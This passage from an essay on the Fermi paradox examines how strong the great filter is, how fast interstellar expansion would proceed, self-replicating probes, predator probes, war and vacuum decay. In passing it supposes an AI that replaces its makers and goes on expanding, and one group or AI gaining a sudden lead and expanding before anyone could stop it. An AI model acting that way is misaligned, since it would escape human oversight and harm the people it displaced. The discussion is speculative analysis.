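The last two rows, in which ordinary dangers are enough, need an early filter of almost exactly the right strength. Kipping and Geraint Lewis have argued that the cosmos is probably either crowded or empty, because anything in between requires a delicate balance. If the combined chance of the early steps could lie anywhere within a range of fifty powers of ten, there is about a one in twenty-five chance that it leaves between 1 and 100 civilisations at our stage. Hanson's example could still be right, but he chose its numbers to match the silence, and most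 other numbers would leave either nobody or far too many civilisations.

The essay *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* accepts that early and late filters could combine, but expects most of the filter to lie in one place unless the parts are "exquisitely well-balanced". The filter can be spread out without such close balance. Nine steps with chances of 1 in 10⁵, 10⁴, 10³, 10³, 10², 10², 10, 10 and 10 multiply to 1 in 10²², and the hardest contributes only five of the 22 powers of ten. The essay is right if one step is vastly more uncertain than the rest, as Sandberg and colleagues think the origin of life is.

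Its other argument is that getting from the simplest brains to something like a dolphin's was probably not very hard. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was probably less than a centimetre long and had at most a very simple brain, so octopuses must have become intelligent separately from us. Dolphins also did so separately, starting from a small mammal that lived among the dinosaurs and was probably less intelligent than an octopus. A filter made of many steps could still be strong enough if some of them were easy. If two of Hanson's eleven steps turned out to be easy, the other nine would need an average chance of about 1 in 280 instead of 1 in 100.

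Multiplying the probabilities of the steps assumes that passing one doesn't change the odds of passing the next. A commenter on the essay gives an example of how it might: crowded parts of the galaxy might have too many supernovae for life to last, while quiet parts might lack the heavy elements needed for industry. The commenter later found that supernovae are not such a threat, but the reasoning still holds. If a tenth of planets meet each of two unrelated conditions, one in a hundred should meet both. If the conditions tend to exclude each other, it could be one in a million, even though neither would look like much of a filter by itself.

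Steps could also be hard or easy together. In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, Verendel and Häggström (2015) examined how this affects the claim that finding alien life would be bad news. They divided the path to a visible civilisation into three probabilities: r that a suitable planet produces primitive life, s that such life reaches our stage, and q that a civilisation like ours becomes visible across the universe. Silence from N planets means that N × r × s × q cannot be much more than one.

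They first treated r, s and q as independent, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Finding primitive life on one planet then lowered the expected value of q, as Hanson and Bostrom had argued. But this prior gives only a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance that r is below 1 in 10⁵⁰, which seems far too confident when life might have needed a very lucky assembly of molecules. So they tried giving equal weight to each power of ten down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the discovery was still bad news.

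The result reversed when they assumed that r, s and q are always equal, as they might be if universes are either generally good or generally bad at producing complex things. Finding primitive life then suggests that our universe is one of the better ones, which raises the expected value of q. Verendel and Häggström think this assumption is too extreme, but they show that a slightly looser version gives the same result. The improvement is still small in absolute terms. With 10²² planets, the discovery would raise the expected value of q from about 1 in 5 billion to about 1 in 40 million.

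## Would a civilisation with a dominant technology spread, and how fast?

To spread, a civilisation must survive, be able to travel between the stars, and include somebody who wants to go. A dominant technology, one that gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, might make the journey possible but still leave open whether anyone would want to make it.

### How long it takes to cross the galaxy

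The galaxy is about 100,000 light years wide. A ship moving at 10 per cent of the speed of light would cross it in a million years, and a ship moving at 1 per cent in ten million. If settlers stop along the way to build the next ships, the stops add to this. Suppose each hop covers a distance d at speed v and a pause of length T follows. The average speed is then

d / (d/v + T)

*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) starts from this formula for a galaxy in which the next suitable star is always in range. Crossing the galaxy takes 10,000 hops of ten light years each.

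| Speed | No pauses | Pauses of 100 years | Pauses of 1,000 years | Pauses of 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1 million years | 2 million | 11 million | 101 million |
| 1% of light speed | 10 million years | 11 million | 20 million | 110 million |

When the pauses are much longer than the flights, faster ships hardly speed up the spread. But even the longest time in the table is only about one per cent of the galaxy's age.

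Hart imagined expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, whose colonies then sent out more expeditions. At a tenth of light speed and without pauses, the expeditions would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if each pause lasted as long as a voyage. Tipler allowed his probes 300 million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). That is an average speed of only about 100 kilometres per second. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues credit both men with the shorter figure, but either is short enough for their argument.

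Hart also checked how much fuel the voyage would need. A ship at a tenth of light speed has kinetic energy equal to about 0.5 per cent of the energy in its mass, and fusing hydrogen releases about 0.7 per cent of the energy in the hydrogen's mass. If a third of the released energy goes into moving the ship, the ship must set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel to speed up and stop again. The travellers could spend the voyage frozen, or their descendants could finish it.

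Carrying people still takes a great deal of energy. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite an estimate that a ship of ten million tonnes, carrying 10,000 people at 5 per cent of light speed, would need 6.9 × 10²⁴ joules. A civilisation of 900 billion people spread across a solar system would use about that much energy in six years.

A machine can be much lighter. Ivliev considers a 10 kg probe at 1 per cent of light speed, or 3 × 10⁶ metres per second:

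E = ½mv² = ½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

His figure is correct for the probe's motion, but it leaves out losses at launch. A square kilometre of solar collectors near the Earth would receive that much energy in about nine hours. The energy needed for the crewed ship would launch about 150 billion of these probes. At 10 per cent of light speed, each probe would need a hundred times as much energy.

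### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. They assume that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task.

The energy would come from a swarm of solar collectors made from the planet Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, which is more than enough for mirrors. The machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. They would use a tenth of the power to launch material into space, which takes about nine million joules per kilogram, and the rest would go into processing the material or be lost. Five years later, that material would be in orbit as collectors, which would turn a third of the sunlight that hits them into useful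 power and beam it back to launch more of the planet.

In five years, one square kilometre of collectors can lift enough material to build about 670 more square kilometres. Six rounds multiply the area by about 9 × 10¹⁶, and the complete swarm needs 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, so thirty years should be roughly enough. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate 31 years, with most of the planet taken apart in the last four. Their exact assumptions matter little because the growth is exponential. If each round took fifty years, six rounds would still take only three centuries.

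Each probe carries a replicator, the part that lands on an asteroid and starts making copies. A detailed design from 1980 weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to copy itself. But Armstrong and Sandberg think 30 grams is reasonable for a future replicator, because an acorn weighs about a gram and builds a tree that makes more acorns.

Electromagnetic guns powered by the swarm would launch the probes, but each probe has to carry its own fuel for slowing down. If u is the effective speed of a rocket's exhaust, the ratio of the mass before braking to the mass afterwards is

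m₀/m₁ = exp[artanh(v/c) / (u/c)]

Their fission rocket has an exhaust velocity, u, of about 4 per cent of the speed of light. Stopping from half the speed of light then takes a ratio of initial to final mass of about a million, so a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of some 31 tonnes, which they round up to 35.

| Braking rocket | Speed | Mass of probe | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Total launch time |
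|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The extra probes allow for collisions with dust. The last column shows how long the swarm would have to devote all its power to the launches, assuming that the guns waste half of it. The fusion option needs the most, 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules, and gives the paper its title. Each probe flies straight to its target galaxy, so there are almost no pauses, and two or three generations of copies are enough to reach every star. (The same reasoning turns distant galaxies into possible sources of visitors, which is why Kipping and Hanson could use their absence to limit how common expansions are.)

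If the replicator had to weigh 500 tonnes, the launches would take between 938 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output, a huge project but a short one on a galactic timescale. Dust is a more serious problem, because the number of probes needed rises exponentially with its density. For the most distant targets at 99 per cent of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to arrive. With ten times as much dust, it would take about 7 × 10¹⁴, and they admit that it might then be hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies. Their case for filling one galaxy is much stronger, because that doesn't require such speeds or distances.

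### Can a machine copy itself?

Tipler's probe needs a universal constructor, which he described as "a machine capable of making any device" (quoted in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*). Self-replication is possible, since living cells do it, but nobody has built a machine that makes all of its own parts from rock.

Ellery, who works on such machines, thinks humans will be able to build them soon, perhaps before engines for interstellar flight. He expects those engines to become practical within half a century. He thinks the probe's AI would have to be capable enough to work in an unfamiliar physical environment and restricted enough to do no harm. He doubts language models can provide such an AI, since they don't learn by sensing and moving.

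Ivliev thinks a probe could work without copying itself fully. It could make simple parts from local material, repair itself, and carry spares of the parts it couldn't make. This would be much easier, but the spares would run out. Putting a probe at each of a hundred billion stars would take a hundred billion sets of the difficult parts, so at least some probes would need to make them along the way. Partial copying is enough for a sparse network of scouts but probably not for filling the galaxy.

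Others worry about copying errors. Sagan and Newman feared that faulty probes would multiply without limit. The scientists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some would evolve into predators and eat the rest. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, answers that visiting every star in the galaxy takes only about a hundred billion copies. Cells in a human body divide about 100,000 times as often over a lifetime, yet many people never get cancer. Predators would also have to stop to copy themselves, so they could not catch probes already moving away on the other side of the galaxy. They could contain an expansion only if they arose all around it.

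This is a good reply to the fear of random errors but is less reassuring about design errors. A program can behave badly in a situation its makers did not foresee, and accurate copying would give every probe the same fault.

### What might slow the expansion or break it up

If settlers move on only when their world gets crowded, population growth determines how fast they spread. In a 1978 simulation, Eric Jones found that the frontier advanced at 6 per cent of the speed of the ships. With ships at a tenth of light speed, the frontier would cross the galaxy in about 17 million years. In 1981, Newman and Sagan assumed much slower growth and treated settlement as diffusion, like a gas spreading through a room. As Drake explains, the frontier then moves far more slowly than the ships, and filling the galaxy takes about as long as the galaxy has existed.

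How fast a civilisation spreads depends heavily on how fast its colonies grow. Suppose a colony must become a million times larger before it sends out ships. At 1 per cent growth a year, that takes roughly 1,400 years. At 0.001 per cent, it takes roughly 1.4 million years, and 10,000 such pauses in a row add up to about 14 billion years.

Newman and Sagan argued that only civilisations with low growth could last. But Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues note that emigrating to another star would do little to relieve overcrowding at home. There is therefore no obvious reason for ships to wait until a planet is full. Newman and Sagan's argument also requires slow growth in every colony. If a few grew faster, they would reach the empty systems first and their descendants would form the frontier.

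Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, assumed instead that many colonies never send out ships. In his model, settlers can travel only a limited distance, and messages between stars take so long that each colony soon develops its own culture. Each colony has a probability P of becoming a colonising culture; otherwise it stays at home. This makes the spread of colonies a problem in percolation, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through porous rock.

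Wiley reports that Landis expected a typical star to have about five others in range, which leaves four to settle, since the settlers came from one of them. If P, the probability that a colony goes on to colonise, is below a quarter, each colonising colony founds fewer than one other colonising colony on average, and the expansion dies out. The real threshold is higher, because neighbouring colonies compete for the same stars. Well above the threshold, the settlers fill nearly everything except small pockets surrounded by colonies that stay at home. Close to it, both the filled and the empty regions are very large, and the Earth might be in an empty one.

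The empty regions last only if the colonies around them never change. Wiley ran the model with P at one third and six neighbours, and the expansion stopped. It started again when he let colonies die and leave gaps for others to pass through. It also started again when he gave each colony a one per cent chance per time step of changing its mind, and any chance above zero is enough, given enough time. A later model by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman doesn't support Landis either, according to Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012). *Invasion percolation solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* (2018) describes a model that does produce large gaps, because the settled region grows slowly in an irregular, branching pattern. Whether such gaps could last for billions of years depends mainly on how permanent a colony's decisions are, and no culture on Earth has stayed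 the same for even a tiny fraction of that time.

Stars also drift past each other, at about 30 kilometres per second near the Sun, and the fastest move at around 100. A settled star can therefore carry its inhabitants within range of new systems. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculate that even with very slow, short-range ships, this drift would carry settlers across the galaxy in at most 300 million years. If the stars were fixed and ships could travel ten light years, settlement could stall when fewer than about 38 per cent of systems were suitable.

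They also consider the possibility that settlers crossed the galaxy long ago and that many of their settlements later died out. Suppose a settlement lasts for a time T_s on average and gets an opportunity to settle another system once every T_l. The share of suitable systems with settlers then levels off at

X = 1 − T_l/T_s

If settlements last a million years and an opportunity to settle another system comes every 500,000, half of the suitable systems are occupied at any time. If opportunities come less than once in a settlement's lifetime, the formula predicts that all settlements die out. In the simulations, however, small clusters of nearby systems kept resettling each other, with large empty regions between them. In one run, a system had about an 89 per cent chance of going at least a million years without settlers. The Earth may also have had settlers in the distant past. If they stayed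 for 10,000 years, four billion years ago, the rocks would almost certainly contain no trace of them.

This explanation works best if good planets are rare. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues call this the Aurora effect, after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which a planet that looks habitable turns out to be unfit to settle. Machines that need only sunlight and asteroids would avoid this problem because they could use nearly every system. If each probe travelled ten light years at 1 per cent of light speed and took a century to build the next, and each settlement lasted a million years, the machines would occupy about 99.9 per cent of systems.

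Machines also don't need to wait for a population to grow. Wiley points out that if a civilisation's members were computer programs, its explorers and settlers could travel on the same ships. On arrival, some would start building the next ships while the rest settled. Machines could still wear out or lose interest in travelling, but the expansion would stop only if this happened to most of them before they had launched even one successful copy.

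### Who would want to go?

Hanson argues that a few enthusiasts would be enough, because those who spread come to outnumber the rest. He expects even people who spend their lives in virtual reality to want more matter and energy for their computers. He adds that historic population growth, which he puts at more than 0.001 per cent a year, would exceed the limits of computation in the observable universe well within a million years. That claim fails at 0.001 per cent a year, because the population would become only about 22,000 times larger in a million years. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would grow by a factor of more than 10⁴³⁰, and his conclusion would hold.

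Armstrong and Sandberg give several examples of who the enthusiasts might be. Some would want to fill the universe with happy lives, some would have religious reasons, and others would be criminals or persecuted minorities trying to escape. As a civilisation gets richer, smaller groups can afford to launch probes on their own.

But if probes reach every star in two or three generations, as their method of expansion allows, faster-spreading colonies have little time to outnumber the others. This weakens Hanson's selection effect once expansion has begun. Selection helps to explain why somebody leaves home, but not why the colonists would use everything they find, which would make them visible.

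According to the instrumental convergence thesis, even a single machine with no competitors has a reason to seek more resources, so the thesis doesn't depend on selection. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it before Bostrom did.

The argument applies less well over long distances. A machine trying to solve a problem at home gains little from a computer 1,000 light years away, since it would wait 2,000 years for a reply. Distant stars are useful mainly for goals that someone can pursue there, such as creating as many happy people as possible or making sure that something survives. So the argument implies that most agents have a reason to use their own solar system, and that a smaller but still large share have a reason to go further.

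### A single authority

The one important exception Hanson allows is a government that controlled a whole civilisation, which could stop selection by preventing anyone from behaving differently. He thinks it would have to regulate births, local economic growth and even the spread of ideas, and it could not be so democratic that the same competition returned through politics. Its motive could be the fear that colonists would one day become rivals.

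A ban on expansion would also have to stop every launch. Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne probe needs almost 5 × 10²⁰ joules, about what humans now use in nine months, so nobody could launch one in secret today. Ivliev's 10 kg probe needs only about what humans use in two seconds. The ban therefore gets harder to enforce as probes get smaller and copy themselves more reliably.

Once a fast probe has left, nobody may be able to catch it, and the expansion of the universe can carry it permanently out of reach if it has enough of a head start. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that the best way to prevent escape is to get everywhere first, by sending out police probes that stop others from settling. In that case, a government that wanted the universe left alone would have to spread through it, though perhaps without changing much that astronomers could see. A government that stayed at home would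 need complete control of its own solar system for as long as it lasted.

### Would a sudden lead speed things up?

If one group, or one AI, suddenly moved far ahead of everyone else, it could expand before anyone could stop it. Armstrong and Sandberg think the time between the first dangerous technologies and the launch of the probes could be as short as a few decades. Ellery adds that whoever goes first can take territory without competition.

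But a sudden lead also removes the competition that Hanson's argument relies on. If twenty independent groups each had a 10 per cent chance of wanting to expand, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them did. If one group dominated the rest, the chance of expansion would fall to 10 per cent, because that group could forbid the others to expand. A lead makes rapid expansion easier, but makes it more likely only if the leader's goals favour it, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect them to. Across many civilisations, the difference mostly disappears, because only one leader needs to want expansion for it to begin.

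Even a leader that wanted to expand might have good reason to wait, because ships that leave later may arrive sooner. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of light speed takes 10,000 years to reach a star 100 light years away. A civilisation that first spent 5,000 years developing ships ten times as fast would get there 4,000 years earlier.

Waiting would also put very few galaxies out of reach. At 99 per cent of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg's probes could reach 4.1 billion galaxies, the most distant about 13 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by roughly one light year per year as the universe expands, so about one galaxy a year moves out of reach. A thousand years spent testing the probes and deciding what they should do would lose about one galaxy in four million.

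Ellery cites a calculation that if the stars of our supercluster could support 10²³ people, each second of delay would lose about 10¹⁴ potential lives. That loss is enormous, but it is a tiny share of what remains possible. If waiting improved the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, the gain would be worth as much as 41 million galaxies, far more than the delay is likely to lose.

If a civilisation waits, someone else may go first. Armstrong and Sandberg think this could push even civilisations that don't want the universe to take it, since each would expect the others to reason the same way. The risk is a much stronger reason to hurry when the rivals are on the same planet, where a lead of a few years might decide the outcome. If the rival is a civilisation in another galaxy that expands at the same speed, starting 1,000 years late moves the eventual border by less than 500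 light years.

None of these reasons for delay would do much to explain the empty sky. A civilisation that waited a million years and then crossed the galaxy at 1 per cent of light speed would finish in eleven million years instead of ten. Delay could explain the empty sky only if almost every civilisation waited hundreds of millions or billions of years.

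## Could a technology end an expansion that has already begun?

Hanson treats expansion as practically irreversible once settlers have spread too far for one supernova to kill them all. He expects that only another expansion could stop them after that, because neighbours would resettle any colony that died. If he is right, a late filter has to act before there are more than a few colonies. But if something can stop a larger expansion, civilisations might start to spread quite often and still leave the sky looking empty.

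### Losing colonies one at a time

Suppose each colony founds new ones at an average rate b and dies at an average rate d, and the fate of one colony has no effect on the others. Let q be the probability that the line begun by one colony eventually dies out. Either the colony dies before founding another, with probability d/(b + d), or it founds a second colony first, with probability b/(b + d). In that case there are two lines, and both must die out, which has probability q². So

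q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

If b is greater than d, the solution is q = d/b. For k independent colonies, the probability that every line fails is

(d/b)^k

If colonies die half as often as they found new ones, 20 colonies have only about a one in a million chance of leaving no lasting descendants. If nine die for every ten founded, 131 colonies are as safe as that, and if 99 die for every 100 founded, it takes about 1,375. All of these are tiny numbers in a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. (The model assumes that there is always somewhere left to settle. In a full galaxy, founding slows until it only replaces losses, but an empty system then has settled neighbours on every side.)

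An expansion can therefore end in two ways. The death rate of colonies can rise above the founding rate and stay there, in which case every line dies out however many colonies there are. Or a shared cause can kill all the colonies, and then having many of them gives no more protection than having many civilisations does when they all face the same filter.

Whatever killed the settlers might settle other stars itself, as an AI that replaced its makers might. Several of the dangers below would therefore change who was expanding without ending the expansion.

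### Faults in every copy

The biologist Axel Kowald has proposed that self-replicating probes suffer an "error catastrophe", in which copying mistakes build up until the probes can no longer reproduce. In the model, this would push the death rate above the founding rate.

Suppose a probe's program has L bits and each has a chance u of coming out wrong when the probe copies itself. A copy is perfect with probability of about e^(−uL). If each probe makes m copies, the perfect line keeps growing as long as

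m × e^(−uL) > 1

If each probe makes two copies, this means fewer than about 0.7 errors per copy on average. A trillion-bit program copied with one error per million bits would far exceed this limit, with a million errors in each copy.

Engineers can easily prevent this by having each probe carry five copies of its program and use the majority value for each bit. A mistake then gets through only if at least three of the five copies are wrong, so the error rate per bit falls from u to about 10u³. In the same example, the average number of errors per copy falls from a million to one in 100,000, and a line of probes that crossed the galaxy in 10,000 hops would have about a 90 per cent chance of arriving without an error. Hardware is harder to protect because worn tools make worse tools, but probes can test parts and discard the bad ones. Error catastrophe is therefore a danger for carelessly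 built probes, and it would have to affect every civilisation's probes to explain why the sky looks empty.

That leaves flaws in the original design, which accurate copying passes on to every probe. A flaw that stopped probes early would prevent the expansion from getting far. To end a large expansion, a flaw would have to stay harmless through thousands of generations and then stop probes everywhere. A clock that failed after a million years could do that. So could a weakness that let a message disable any probe it reached, and the message would travel at the speed of light.

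People might be vulnerable to messages too. Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, worries about "memetic hazards", ideas so contagious that they topple civilisations or persuade them to give up their goals. *Space settlement and the time of perils* says that misaligned AI and pernicious ideologies could spread between settlements that were safe from physical attack. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks the risks of disease, war and tyranny are somewhat correlated across planets, while those of unaligned AI and vacuum collapse are "almost completely correlated".

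The more the colonies differ, the less likely a single flaw or idea is to destroy them all. Hanson expects that, without faster-than-light travel to keep them alike, distant colonies will develop different cultures, languages and bodies. A few that had rebuilt their computers, or had stopped listening to their neighbours, could survive and resettle the rest. If d/b is 0.5, twenty such colonies would make a recovery almost certain.

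### Predators among the probes

Copying errors might also turn some probes into the predators that Chyba and Hand suggested. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested whether such predators could empty the galaxy. He used the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. At a single star, the numbers of prey R and predators P change as follows:

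dR/dt = b_R R(1 − R/K) − d_R R P

dP/dt = b_P P R − d_P P

The prey multiply at a rate b_R until they approach K, the most prey the star's resources can support. Predators destroy them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet. Predators multiply by eating prey and otherwise die off.

Forgan linked 500 stars into a network, with both kinds of probe travelling between neighbours. In his standard case each star can support 20,000 prey. The equations for a single star settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. The predators keep the prey 95 per cent below the number the star could support, but they can't wipe them out, because they starve as prey become scarce. When Forgan slowed travel between the stars, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle. When he let resources or travel rates vary from star to star, the numbers kept rising and falling, but the galaxy still held plenty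 of probes. A loss of 95 per cent accounts for little more than one of the filter's 21 powers of ten.

Equations of this kind can make populations look safer than they are, since they let a species recover from a thousandth of an animal. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, mention this problem but think there is a more important one. Forgan's predators live only on other probes. A mutation that made a probe treat its relatives as food would probably leave it able to mine asteroids as well. With x for the original probes and y for the predators, their equations are

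dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here α is the growth rate of the originals, β measures their losses to predators, and B is the small rate at which they mutate into predators. The predators gain δxy from hunting and die at a rate γ, but they also grow at a rate A by using ordinary resources. If A is larger than γ, they multiply even with nothing to hunt. Once there are more than (α − B)/β predators, the originals decline towards extinction. The predators then spread about as fast as the originals would have without any mutation.

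Chen and colleagues conclude that predators explain the empty sky even less well than Forgan thought, because they replace the first settlers and keep spreading. Later mutants may replace them in turn. If the predators can eat only probes, however, their numbers may rise and fall with those of their prey, or both populations may level off. A safety feature could make such predators more likely. If designers program probes to stop gathering resources when they no longer recognise their own kind, one mutation might affect both abilities and produce a predator that depends entirely on its prey.

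A civilisation might also deliberately build machines to hunt down others, which science fiction calls berserkers. Ellery argues that a civilisation that knows nothing about its neighbours faces a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which the safest move is to destroy them before they can attack. A single launch could be enough to do this. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who imagines one probe that copies itself from star to star, builds giant lasers and fires at every planet with signs of technology.

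Hanson asks why berserkers wouldn't also colonise the systems they visited, since that would give them more machines to fight with and leave less for their rivals. If they did, their own expansion would be visible. To be consistent with a sky that looks empty, they would have to keep their numbers low and wait quietly for victims, and they must also have missed us. The Earth has been sending out radio waves for about a century, so a listener within 50 light years has had time to notice and to hit us with a laser. Berserkers could still be waiting further away, but it looks doubtful that they watch every star.

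### War and enforced bans

A war could end an expansion if colonies died faster than survivors could found new ones. If a million colonies each founded a new one every 1,000 years but survived for only 500 once war broke out, both on average, the expected number of colonies would fall below one after about 14,000 years. The fighting would have to stay that intense until the last colony had gone, although wars usually slacken as enemies become harder to find. If it eased sooner, somebody would win and could expand into the empty systems.

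The answer depends largely on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in an interstellar war. In 2025 Stone thought attackers eventually would, since a nuclear war could destroy in an hour a country that took centuries to build. In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), he leaned towards defenders, based on physics. Distance helps defenders because an attacker ten light years away sees a target where it was ten years ago, and a laser beam takes another ten years to arrive. In those 20 years, a space habitat that accelerated at only a millionth of the Earth's gravity could move further than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Planets can't dodge this way, so a war might destroy the inhabited planets and leave many of the habitats.

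The writer Phil Torres has argued that colonising space would lead to a Hobbesian world in which colonies would fight because they could not trust or govern each other. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this argument "largely flawed and unpersuasive". For war to be the great filter, it would have to be much worse than Torres describes, killing everyone and leaving no self-replicating weapons behind.

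The problem with a ban is that somebody has to catch the settlers who have already left. If faster-than-light travel were possible, Hanson can imagine that the first civilisation to expand happened to have a strong central government that valued the natural look of the universe. That civilisation could overtake everyone else and enforce its preference. Without such travel, he thinks nearly all civilisations would need to share the preference, and holding it would have to put them at no disadvantage in a conflict with those that did not.

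Stone's sequel proposes a limit on how many star systems anyone may own, enforced by an authority with more resources than anyone else. This might keep the peace, but the expansion would continue under that authority's control.

Even a danger that reliably ended expansions would have to act early to explain why the sky looks empty. Suppose that settlers in each of many galaxies flourish for ten million years and then vanish along with everything they built. Over ten billion years, each galaxy would look settled for a thousandth of the time. Astronomers should then see roughly a thousand times fewer settled galaxies than if settlement lasted, a reduction of three powers of ten. The filter would still have to account for the other 18, although the reduction is larger if the settlers would otherwise have spread to other galaxies.

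### Disasters from physics

Hanson imagines people creating small new universes, or "baby universes". If making one set off an explosion like a supernova, it could in principle destroy a civilisation and its colonies together. Such an explosion would be dangerous within perhaps a few dozen light years. Settlers moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light would be 50 light years away after 5,000 years, so one explosion would not end an expansion older than that.

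Baby universes explain why nobody sets out better than they explain why an expansion ends. Every colony might eventually make one, which would raise the death rate, but colonies that chose not to would survive and take over the empty space, by the same selection that Hanson relies on elsewhere. If baby universes did end an expansion, they would leave supernova-like flashes, empty neighbourhoods and perhaps descendants flourishing in universes that nobody here could reach.

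Strange matter, which a particle collider might create in the form of strangelets, could spread from star to star on its own. Stone gives it a 20 per cent chance of being a real danger. A civilisation that noticed it spreading might be able to contain it or leave. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) add in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that a slower-than-light chain reaction of this kind would appear to us as dark spheres in the sky, and astronomers have not found any.

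Vacuum decay is more dangerous because it would spread at almost the speed of light. Empty space is filled with fields that have settled into a low-energy state, but a state with even less energy may exist. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, to a boulder at the bottom of a valley. If there is a deeper valley, meaning a state with less energy, then our vacuum is a "false vacuum", and space could one day fall into the true one.

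The change would start in a tiny bubble. A bubble of radius R gains energy in proportion to its volume but has to pay for its surface, so its total energy is

E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

where σ is the energy cost per unit of surface and ε is the energy released per unit of volume. A bubble smaller than R = 2σ/ε shrinks and disappears. A larger one grows, and the energy it releases drives its wall outwards at nearly the speed of light. *Destroying the universe* (2026) compares this with a fizzy drink, in which small bubbles dissolve again and large ones grow. Inside the bubble there would be no chemistry as we know it, and according to a calculation that Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia published in 1980, the new space would probably collapse. So vacuum decay would leave no survivors in its path and nobody to take their place.

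### Could anyone set it off?

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists how likely it is that our vacuum is a false one. Twenty replied, and their average answer was 45.6 per cent. Seven said between 70 and 95 per cent, mostly because the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, predicts it. Another seven said 10 per cent or less, and many of them doubted that the theory holds at the very high energies involved. The other six said 50 per cent, often to mean that nobody can know.

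The survey's next question was how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay if our vacuum is false. The published average is 18.8 per cent, but eleven physicists said zero and five said 90 per cent or more. (Those five alone should bring the average of the 20 answers to at least 22.5 per cent, so the published figures seem to contain an error.) The five argued that a determined civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. Four of those who said zero argued that if the decay could be triggered, the hot early universe or some later natural event would already have triggered it.

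*Destroying the universe* gives reasons to doubt both arguments. The energy needed is less than a kilojoule, about enough to warm a cup of water by one degree, but it must arrive as a large number of Higgs particles converging in step on one tiny region. Colliding beams of ordinary particles would swamp this pattern with debris. No natural explosion produces the pattern either, so the universe's survival is little evidence of what engineers could do. However, nobody has any idea how they would produce it.

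Very small black holes might also set off the decay, though physicists disagree about this. Making one could require particles at the Planck energy, at which gravity becomes as important as the other forces. An accelerator that reached this energy with today's methods would be almost as long as the radius of the galaxy. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* describes a hypothetical, better one that would fit inside the Oort cloud, the shell of comets around the solar system, and calls such an experiment a concern for every civilisation in the universe.

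*Destroying the universe* puts the overall chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay at about 25 per cent. Some 10 points of this come from the Higgs field and 16, which is a guess, from physics that nobody yet understands (the two overlap slightly). All these accounts require equipment far beyond the reach of a civilisation on one planet, so if vacuum decay does end civilisations, they are probably large ones.

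### Can settlers outrun a disaster?

A danger that moves more slowly than the frontier never catches it. Predators, warships and strange matter could destroy the middle of a settled region while its edge kept growing. But the frontier's speed has to be averaged over its stops. Settlers who fly at nearly the speed of light and pause for a century every ten light years advance at only about 9 per cent of light speed, so a danger travelling at 10 per cent without stopping could overtake them.

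If space were not expanding, a bubble moving at light speed would catch every slower frontier in the end. If it starts at the settlers' home a time T after they leave, and their average speed is v, it reaches them at

t = T / (1 − v/c)

after their departure. With a head start of a million years, settlers at half the speed of light have two million years in all, and those at 99 per cent have 100 million.

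But space is expanding, and faster all the time. A bubble that starts today can never reach the most distant galaxies, and one that starts later can reach even fewer. *Destroying the universe* models settlers who spread from galaxy to galaxy, with decay beginning in some of the galaxies a time T after they arrive. If the universe expands at a constant rate H, the outermost settlers escape if

v/c > e^(−HT)

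Taking 1/H as 14 billion years gives the following speeds.

| Time between settling a galaxy and triggering decay there | Speed the frontier needs to escape |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.993% of light speed |
| 100 million years | 99.3% |
| 1 billion years | 93.1% |

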